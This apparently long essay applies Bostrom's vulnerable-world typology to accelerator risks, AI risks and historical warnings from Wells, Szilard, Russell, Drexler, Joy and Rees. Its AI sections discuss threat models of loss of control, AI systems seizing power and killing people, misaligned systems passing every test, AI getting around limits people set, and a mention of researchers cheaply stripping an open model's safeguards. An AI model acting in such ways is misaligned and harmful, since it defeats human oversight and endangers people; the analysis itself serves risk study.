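Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark. Strange matter would contain a third. Some physicists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter, and that an accelerator might produce small clumps of it, called strangelets. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the whole planet. This disaster would happen only if all of these suppositions were true. Physicists have also considered whether a collision could create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

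The main evidence that particle accelerators are safe comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of these collisions are more energetic than any in an accelerator. Since the Moon and stars have survived them, accelerator collisions seem to be safe.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two complications. One is that the two kinds of collision can leave their products moving at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through. The beams in an accelerator collide head-on, so what they create can be slow enough to stay and do damage. In 1999, Dar and colleagues dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down and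 end up inside new stars, which would then explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator in New York State, was less than 2 in a billion per year.

The other complication is observer selection. Suppose cosmic rays had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 planets like Earth. Any remaining observers would live on the surviving planets, so Earth's survival is very weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years.

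They closed it by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were frequently destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before there had been much time for a disaster. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They combined this with a 2000 review of RHIC's safety by Jaffe and colleagues and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

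Giddings and Mangano used three lines of argument in 2008 to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, would be harmless:

- Several different theories predict that such small black holes would evaporate immediately.
- If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth instead of passing through it, and the Earth has survived.
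- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Observer selection does not undermine the argument about dense stars, because people on Earth would still be alive to notice if distant stars were missing.

### What nature has not tried

The cosmic-ray argument works well because nature has already done nearly the same experiment a vast number of times. Nielsen explains why similar arguments can fail for things that people design. His example is Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. The fact that the oceans haven't frozen therefore doesn't show that Ice-9 would be hard to make, because someone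 who understood water well could make the dangerous arrangement directly.

A strand of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. If 10³⁰ new ones had arisen in nature every second since the Earth formed, only about one in ten trillion would have appeared by now. The lack of a natural disaster is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous sequence exists. The great majority of the untried sequences are surely harmless, however, so their number alone is no evidence that any of them is dangerous.

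Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Until they understood the chemistry, the inhabitants would have had good reason to think their world was safe.

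The first chemist burning the planet by accident would be a Type-0 vulnerability. If the chemist survived and published the method, it would become Type-1, because anyone could light the sand. Lightning or a meteor would probably have lit it long before, unless no natural event had ever brought enough oxygen and heat together. Nielsen's example requires such a planet, and he doesn't estimate how common they are. But the example shows that a long history without disasters can be misleading if the inhabitants are about to create conditions that have never occurred before.

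### When the safety argument is wrong

Physicists have sometimes given extremely low estimates of the risk from accelerators. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The total probability is

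P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if it did. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000000101

or about 1 in 10 million. This is about 100 times the report's estimate, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

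| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

When a safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Lowering the claimed risk to 1 in 10⁴⁰ therefore makes almost no difference to the overall risk, while making a flaw less likely reduces it substantially.

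An estimate of a one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists may be more careful, but the 1999 analysis of RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

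The risk if there is a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the last row of the table shows how much depends on it. Something can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. If most flaws are like the one that Tegmark and Bostrom found, the true risk could be close to the claimed one. Ord and colleagues reply that, with so many lives at stake, nobody should assume this risk is very low without an argument. With a population of 8.2 billion, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone means about 820 expected deaths, compared with about 8 at the claimed risk of 1 in a billion.

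One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their argument might be wrong. But even someone who is 90 per cent confident that the report's estimate should be taken at face value would have to raise it from 1 in a billion to about 11 in a billion.

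None of this shows that a Type-0 vulnerability exists. Such a vulnerability requires a technology whose discovery leads to devastation by default, and a risk of 1 in 10 million is far too low to qualify. About 7 million independent experiments, each with that risk, would bring the total risk to 50 per cent. The formula is more useful for deciding how to check a dangerous experiment than for deciding whether the world is vulnerable.

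### What caution and review can do

The third row of the table shows how much a second safety argument could reduce the risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, two teams may rely on the same textbooks and miss the same errors. If a tenth of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1 in 90 million.

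Ord suggests that, without giving up secrecy, the Manhattan Project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against the test and had a separate group of physicists study ignition from scratch. Experiments can also help. The Oak Ridge measurements would have been more useful before Trinity than years after it, and better measurements of lithium-7 might have warned the designers of Castle Bravo.

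But reviewers can only check for dangers that current science allows them to imagine. Teller was able to think of atmospheric ignition three years before the first nuclear test. In the nineteenth century, however, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is actually about 4.5 billion. One thing he left out was the heat from radioactivity, and a red team of his contemporaries could not have pointed this out because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet.

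Bostrom notes that risk assessment reduces the danger only if it leads to some other precaution. If one laboratory finds a worrying result and cancels its experiment, other laboratories still have to learn of the danger, believe it and agree to stop.

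## Where AI risks fall in the typology

The phrase "AI risk" covers several different scenarios. A cult might use AI to make a weapon, a company might launch a dangerous system to beat a rival, an economy might gradually stop needing people, or a carefully tested system might have a flaw that nobody noticed. Each falls under a different type according to Bostrom's sorting questions.

| Scenario | Type | What would change the type |
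|---|---|---|
| A few murderous people use AI to gain the means of mass killing | Type-1 | If only governments could get the means and had ordinary reasons to use them, Type-2a |
| A developer launches a system that it knows may be unsafe, because a rival might launch first | Type-2a | If the developers would have gone ahead even with a binding agreement, Type-0 |
| Companies, governments and households hand over decisions to AI until people have little influence left | Type-2b | If a few powerful actors could bring this about alone, Type-2a |
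| Developers launch a system that they wrongly believe is safe | Type-0 | If they cut their testing short to stay ahead of a rival, Type-2a |

The most important fact is usually whether the developers would have stopped if they could have reached agreement with each other. If so, they needed a way to coordinate. If they would all have gone ahead anyway, they needed better information, and a treaty would have helped only by giving them more time to find it.

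### Misuse by small groups

In the Type-1 scenario, AI gives people who already want to commit mass murder the skill to do it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific expertise, but only limited success in its attacks. He worries that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost everything, would greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". Today's systems may already help a little. Righetti's estimates imply that an AI able to coach people through laboratory work would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker about seven times as likely, though such an epidemic would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

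If a few companies run all of the most capable AI systems, they can refuse dangerous requests and report users who make such requests. They lose that control once anyone can download a capable system and alter it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

AI can also help defenders. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, still expects biological attackers to stay ahead, partly because a living body is harder to repair than to damage and because treatments, unlike weapons, have to be safe.

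### A race to launch

Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence in Type-2a. In unfavorable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to another developer willing to take greater risks.

Even a developer with good motives could choose to launch. Suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, that another year of safety work would lower this to 1 per cent, and that a less careful rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk. Suppose also that only the first launch matters. If the rival will launch within the year with probability r, the risk from waiting, in per cent, is

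20r + 1 × (1 − r)

This is more than 10 per cent when r is above about 47 per cent. Above that threshold, a leader who cared only about avoiding disaster would launch, even though an agreement to wait would cut the risk to 1 per cent. A leader who also wanted to win would launch at a lower r. If losing the race seemed as bad as an extra 5 percentage points of risk, the threshold would fall to about 38 per cent.

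In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for this kind of agreement in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter urging AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify. No general pause followed, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

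The call for a pause fits the Type-2a account, in which developers might stop together but not alone. It is weak evidence, though, because many signatories did not run AI companies, and a pause would also help lagging companies catch up.

Companies can also hold back without an agreement. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and did not release it until November. But GPT-2 was worth far less than a superintelligence would be, so OpenAI gave up much less by waiting than the leader in Bostrom's race would.

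Even if every developer followed the agreed rules, an AI system could still cause a Type-0 disaster, one that none of them expected.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilization without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labor, and US consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate and represent their citizens. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would not need workers, and a government that taxed AI profits would depend much less on its people.

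This outcome can occur even if no company wants it. Each delegates because AI is cheaper or makes better decisions, and a company that insists on close human oversight loses business. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other half delegates to AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the companies that kept people in charge make up only about 9 per cent of the industry, even if none of them has changed its policy or gone bankrupt.

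Voters could try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They add that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient system can still replace workers if its owner wants it to.

Gradual loss of control is a Type-2b scenario because many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes it as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It would be closer to Type-0 if most companies and governments wrongly expected to benefit and so would have delegated just as much to AI under a binding agreement.

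It is less clear whether the result would count as civilizational devastation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and other necessities. Absolute disempowerment could easily kill more than 15 per cent of humanity. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, and GDP might even rise sharply, so it would meet Bostrom's threshold only if losing control of the future is as bad as 1.2 billion deaths, which is a question about values. The stricter version of the hypothesis fits better, because it covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

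Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, mainly to explain why it might fail. But Jedlička also expects that resistance could cause major social conflict. If governments or large companies were drawn into a war over AI, a slow Type-2b problem could become a Type-2a one.

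### A system that passes every test

Suppose all the leading developers agree to wait until a new system has passed every test they can think of. The system passes, they all approve the launch, and the system devastates civilization. This would be a Type-0 vulnerability, because better coordination would not have changed their decision.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, describe two kinds of malfunction that could lead to a loss of control. One is *misalignment*, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended. The other is "pure malfunction", in which the goals are fine but the system stops working properly. In their example, which was harmless, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain very rare string of letters. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, proving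 in advance that a system had no such flaws would be extremely hard.

A Type-0 vulnerability requires that discovering a technology leads to devastation by default, so one faulty AI system is not enough. Superintelligence might qualify if the standard way of training it always produced dangerous goals and the standard tests always missed them. The first developer to succeed would then cause the disaster, even if it acted responsibly.

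A real disaster could easily involve both competition and error, since a developer in a hurry does fewer tests. It is Type-2a if competition led the developers to skip tests that would have revealed the flaw, and Type-0 if nobody at the time knew of a test that could have revealed it.

### When the actor is a machine

Bostrom's default condition includes a wide range of recognizably human motives, and his typology assumes the actors are people or the states and organizations they run. An AI agent that pursued its own goals would not fit easily into this typology.

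One solution is to classify the disaster by the human decision that allowed it. The disaster is Type-2a if people released the agent to beat a rival, Type-0 if they released it because they thought it was safe, and Type-2b if millions of users each gave AI agents a little more access to bank accounts, factories and power grids. This works while people can still make a different decision. It is less useful once AI agents with their own goals are widespread, because the danger then depends on those goals and the agents' abilities. Police would have to monitor software as well as people, and the threat of prison would do little to deter a program that could copy itself.

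*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) avoids this difficulty by classifying disasters by who intends to kill. It covers only disasters that kill all or almost all humans, and gives one fictional scenario for each category.

| Who intends to kill | Scenario | Closest type in Bostrom's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines dominate the economy and replace farmland with solar panels, and most people starve | Type-2b |
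| States | Automated border defences escalate a conflict into a world war | Type-2a |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one uses a biological weapon | Type-2a |
| Individuals | Groups that want everyone dead use AI to prepare their attack | Type-1 |
| AI | AI systems seize power and later kill the people they no longer need | Depends on why people released them |

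Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every case, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. But they group together disasters that need different remedies. An accident that nobody could have foreseen and a gradual slide into poverty both count as "nobody". The "AI" category includes both a system that its developers rushed out and one that they thought was safe. It is therefore useful to ask Critch and Tsimerman's question, which shows whose behavior is dangerous, as well as Bostrom's, which shows whether an agreement between developers could have prevented the disaster.

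Stix and colleagues focus on what an AI system has access to. In their "state of vulnerability", an advanced system has, or could get, such extensive capabilities, resources and permissions that a malfunction would be enough to cause a loss of control. People might create this state by mistake or to keep up with competitors, and Bostrom's types cover those cases well. But an AI system might also create it by getting around limits that people had set, which doesn't clearly fit any of his types.

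In Bostrom's terms, this state is an open vulnerability. Stix and colleagues recommend continual testing, monitoring and emergency planning to prevent the triggering event, which would be a form of stabilization. However, their "loss of control" includes damage that people could eventually contain, so some cases could fall well below Bostrom's threshold.

Stix and colleagues think that a world in this state would almost certainly lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that the chance of a malfunction is zero. This need not follow if the risk keeps falling. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. They could reply that the risk changes whenever people give a system new abilities or a new job, and that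 the pressure to do so will grow. The outcome then depends on whether safety improves faster than people expand what AI is allowed to do.

### Would a superintelligence add much risk?

Sotos argues that a hostile superintelligence might add very little risk. An intelligence with no connection to the outside world cannot hurt anyone. To end civilization, a superintelligence would have to use what he calls a peripheral system, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. People already control systems like these, so the superintelligence would be just one more entity able to misuse them.

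He calculates the effect with his earlier model of how long civilization can expect to last. If N entities can each end civilization with probability P a year, one more like them shortens its median lifetime, in years, by about

0.7 ÷ (N × (N + 1) × P)

The loss from adding one more entity shrinks roughly with the square of N, the number already able to end civilization. With P at one in a million, the loss is 28 days when N is 3,000 and less than 7 hours when N is 30,000.

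Sotos also considers an AI far more dangerous than any person, to which he assigns a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization each year. That is equivalent to 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. He thinks a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a murderous superintelligence and will arrive sooner. He does not calculate how much this AI would shorten civilization's lifetime. The figures in the last column below come from applying his method.

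| People able to end civilization | Median lifetime without AI | Loss from an AI as dangerous as one person | Median lifetime with an AI at 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 347,000 years | 116,000 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 9 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

The dangerous AI makes little difference only in the bottom row, where civilization was about to end anyway. Sotos's own example shows how much one unusual actor can matter. If 2,755 billionaires and billionaire families each had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilization, its median lifetime would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years.

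The more likely people are to end civilization themselves, the less an AI can add to the total risk. If people had a 99 per cent chance of doing so within 20 years, an AI could add at most 1 percentage point. But if 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year, their combined chance over 20 years would be only about 6 per cent, and an AI could add up to 94 percentage points.

An AI also might not count as one entity, because it could run as many copies. The copies would not act independently, since a flaw that made one murderous would probably affect them all. An AI might get past defences that would stop any human attacker, or invent new weapons. Sotos accepts that it could invent them, but thinks it would not need to if people had left existing weapons unprotected.

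He still considers AI dangerous, and thinks the most dangerous software will be "savants", programs that far exceed human ability in only one or a few fields. This is because he expects them to help more people make biological weapons before any superintelligence exists. But general-purpose models have taken on some of this role, including the OpenAI model that matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2025. His practical advice is stronger than his calculation, because protecting laboratories, weapons and infrastructure helps whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Even a brilliant machine might need physical supplies that take time to produce, which would give people a chance to stop it.

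### Dangerous knowledge and the limits of alignment

Nielsen agrees with Sotos that the means of destruction matter more than whether a machine rebels. But he thinks superintelligence would be extremely important, because it could discover new means of destruction and make them available to far more people.

Nielsen doubts that the problem can be solved by *aligning* individual AI systems, which means making them behave as people intend. A well-aligned system might refuse to help a murderer. But armed forces, open-source groups and people who object to any limit on the pursuit of truth may want systems without such restrictions. They can also reuse alignment techniques to make those systems more capable. Nielsen made a similar point in 2023 about proposals for provably safe AI, which he thought would work only if good actors built the systems.

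The underlying difficulty is that the same knowledge can often both help and harm. Biologists who learn how a virus evades the immune system can design better gene therapies, but someone else could use that knowledge to make a disease worse. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the problem to fire. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials and fire detection, but nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down houses.

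This argument is strong for Type-1 scenarios, where a murderer needs only one unrestricted system, but much weaker for Type-0, where a single misaligned system could cause the disaster and aligning that system would prevent it. Even in Type-1 cases, restricting the best systems can give defenders time. If unrestricted systems are a year behind, defenders have a year to find and fix weaknesses.

The typology does not capture the risk of faster discovery. A superintelligence that sped up all of science would be less a black ball than a faster way of drawing from the urn. Suppose that at the present pace people would discover an easy way to make a weapon of mass destruction in 200 years, and that countries would need 30 years to prepare for it. If AI made research ten times faster, they would discover it in 20 years. It would be a Type-1 vulnerability at either pace, but at the faster one countries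 would not have enough time to prepare.

AI would speed up research on defences too. But Nielsen worries that many defences also require new laws, inspections or buildings, and that institutions change more slowly than technology.

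## Earlier warnings, from Wells and Szilard to Joy and Rees, and how they fared

People have feared for more than a century that inventions will arrive before institutions can cope with them. Several writers and scientists before Bostrom described such a danger and proposed a remedy, so we can check how well they predicted the future and whether anyone took their advice.

### Wells and the handbag bomb

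H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described "atomic bombs" three decades before anyone built one. In the story, airmen drop them by hand during a world war in 1956 and destroy most of the world's great cities. That is a Type-2a disaster, but Wells also foresaw a Type-1 vulnerability. His narrator explains that destruction had become so easy that "any little body of malcontents could use it", and that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city.

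Wells's remedy was world government. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, where they give up their sovereignty and take control of all bomb material. One king secretly keeps some bombs, and the new government has to track them down.

Wells predicted the physics very well. He dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie discovered it in Paris in 1934. Real atomic bombs arrived 11 years before his fictional war. By the 1960s the US Army had a nuclear charge that one soldier could carry on his back. But the malcontents never got one, because fissile material was so hard to make. Nor did two real atomic bombings lead to a world government.

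### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, he recalls learning in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, which might make a chain reaction possible, and saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He mainly feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first and use it in the coming war, a Type-2a danger, unlike the imaginary Szilard of "easy nukes", who mainly fears small groups. He tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing.

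Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard suggested as early as 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also disliked secrecy and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

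After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

In March 1939, two teams at Columbia found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi still wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision, and the teams asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British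 physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

Joliot's team in Paris rejected Szilard's secrecy proposal for several reasons. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that he might send a cable about it. No cable came for weeks, so the team assumed he had dropped the idea, and published its own discovery of the neutrons. The proposal that finally arrived seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. The French doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who didn't. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had announced the same result.

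Columbia then gave up on secrecy too, partly because of another mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard had told the physicist himself, and the physicist had promised to keep quiet.

A clearer letter or a more famous signatory might therefore have saved the agreement. But the agreement was not very secure if one laboratory could wreck it because of a misleading news report, and the French had good reason to doubt that private copies would stay out of German hands.

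Szilard did better in 1940. In February, the American Institute of Physics (1940) confirmed that it would hold his paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon until he released it. (He also used the paper as a threat. Einstein wrote a letter saying that it would appear in due course if the government was not interested in the work.) Weart traces what happened to this and other findings:

| Finding | Published at the time? | What followed |
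|---|---|---|
| Splitting uranium releases neutrons (March 1939) | Yes, first in Paris | Fermi saw no further point in secrecy |
| Each split releases three or four neutrons (April 1939; the true average is about 2.5) | Yes | Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it can be used in a reactor (spring 1940) | No | German scientists measured carbon wrongly and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of |
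| A reactor could make a new element that would also split, later named plutonium (May 1940) | No | Germany did not get what Weart thinks could have been an essential clue |
| Uranium can turn into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium (June 1940) | Yes | Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped to settle the argument for censorship |

That summer, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether to publish them. The scheme was voluntary. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, calls it "very successful in preventing publication".

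Breit had advantages Szilard had lacked a year earlier. Germany was overrunning France, so few physicists still needed convincing. He had to persuade a few editors rather than every laboratory, and he told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates.

Nobody knows how much difference the secrecy made. Weart says only that publishing the carbon result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy may have delayed a wartime enemy by a few years, but in the "easy nukes" scenario it would have to work against everyone, forever.

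### Renouncing war, or muddling through

On 28 November 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that atomic bombs would soon become both cheaper and much more destructive. He explained that one might set off a far larger explosion by fusing hydrogen, and the United States tested such a device seven years later. He also asked a question very close to Bostrom's: could a scientific society continue to exist, or "must such a society inevitably bring itself to destruction?" He answered that unless war stopped, civilization would end, leaving only a few destitute survivors.

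The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, which Einstein signed shortly before his death, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Its 11 signatories urged governments to renounce war and settle all their disputes peacefully. They thought a ban on the bombs would be useful but not enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. One of the signatories was Joliot, who had turned down Szilard's plan 16 years earlier.

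Governments did not renounce war, and they did not accept international control of atomic energy when the United States proposed it in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The manifesto did lead to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. No nuclear war has followed so far, so Russell's choice between ending war and ending civilization was too stark, at least for the first 80 years. He gave too little weight to the possibility that governments would keep their bombs but be afraid to use them.

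In "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that countries had previously absorbed technical change by spreading over more territory, but that weapons and industry now operated on a global scale. For the explosions that would be possible by 1980, he wrote, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable".

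Von Neumann also expected governments to learn to control the climate, for example by darkening polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight. He worried that they might use this power against each other, which would be another Type-2a danger. He noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about 1°F, and global warming later became the standard example of a Type-2b problem. His record as a forecaster is mixed. Warming from carbon dioxide has continued, but governments still cannot steer the climate as he imagined, and energy did not become free within a few decades, as he thought it might.

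John von Neumann saw no point in banning dangerous technologies, because the useful and harmful ones were too closely connected to separate. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote. He recommended patience, flexibility and good judgement from day to day. Governments later handled nuclear weapons in roughly this way, through measures such as a test ban and a hotline. His advice is too vague to count as a successful prediction, however, and people still disagree about how much of the governments' success was luck.

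### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Some could build copies of themselves. If each machine needed 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the number after t seconds would be

2^(t/1,000)

After ten hours, one self-replicating machine would have become more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of raw material long before then. Drexler worried that a tough replicator able to consume almost anything could use living things as raw material, and might turn the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

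Drexler opposed banning the technology because he thought a ban would hand the lead to less careful countries. He wanted democracies to develop it first, in sealed laboratories, and to build defences before dangerous replicators could spread.

Drexler later played down the risk of accidental runaway replication. In a 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that building one would take a deliberate and very difficult design effort. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In Bostrom's terms, Drexler's revised view moves the danger from Type-0 to Type-1 if small groups could build the replicators, or to Type-2a if only states could. Nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, so neither view has been tested.

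Gray goo reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because knowledge alone might be enough to use them, without the rare materials or large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He called this second danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and it is very nearly Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability.

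Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to check compliance and a code of ethics for scientists. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972.

Nobody relinquished any of the three fields, and in the same year the US government launched a large program to fund nanotechnology. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 biological weapons ban, which Joy had used as a precedent, but secretly built up an enormous weapons program that Russia admitted to only in 1992. The ban had no inspections, so this supports Joy's demand for them, but it also shows how much a country can hide when the work requires only laboratories.

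John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied to Joy within weeks. They accused him of tunnel vision, arguing that he had projected the technology forward but left out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would shape it. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until consumers began to boycott it and Monsanto suspended work on sterile seeds. They also pointed out that nanotechnology had barely progressed beyond the design stage.

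They were right about nanotechnology and right that society would push back, but the strongest pushback was not against the greatest dangers. Rees (2021) notes in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article about a bet between the two men, that the European Union still severely restricts genetically modified crops, although more than 300 million Americans have eaten them for two decades without harm. In 2011, two research groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make H5N1 influenza more transmissible. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 but relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had made the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that someone could do the same with smallpox. Consumers who can boycott a food in shops have no similar power over an experiment they learn of only after it is finished.

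### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, estimated in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilization had at most an even chance of surviving to 2100. He was especially worried about biotechnology, and had already offered a public bet on the website Long Bets that one act of "bioterror" or one case of "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, with the six months beginning before the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Bioterror by a lone attacker is a Type-1 danger, but bioerror is often closer to Type-2a, since a laboratory gains from risky research while everyone shares the losses.

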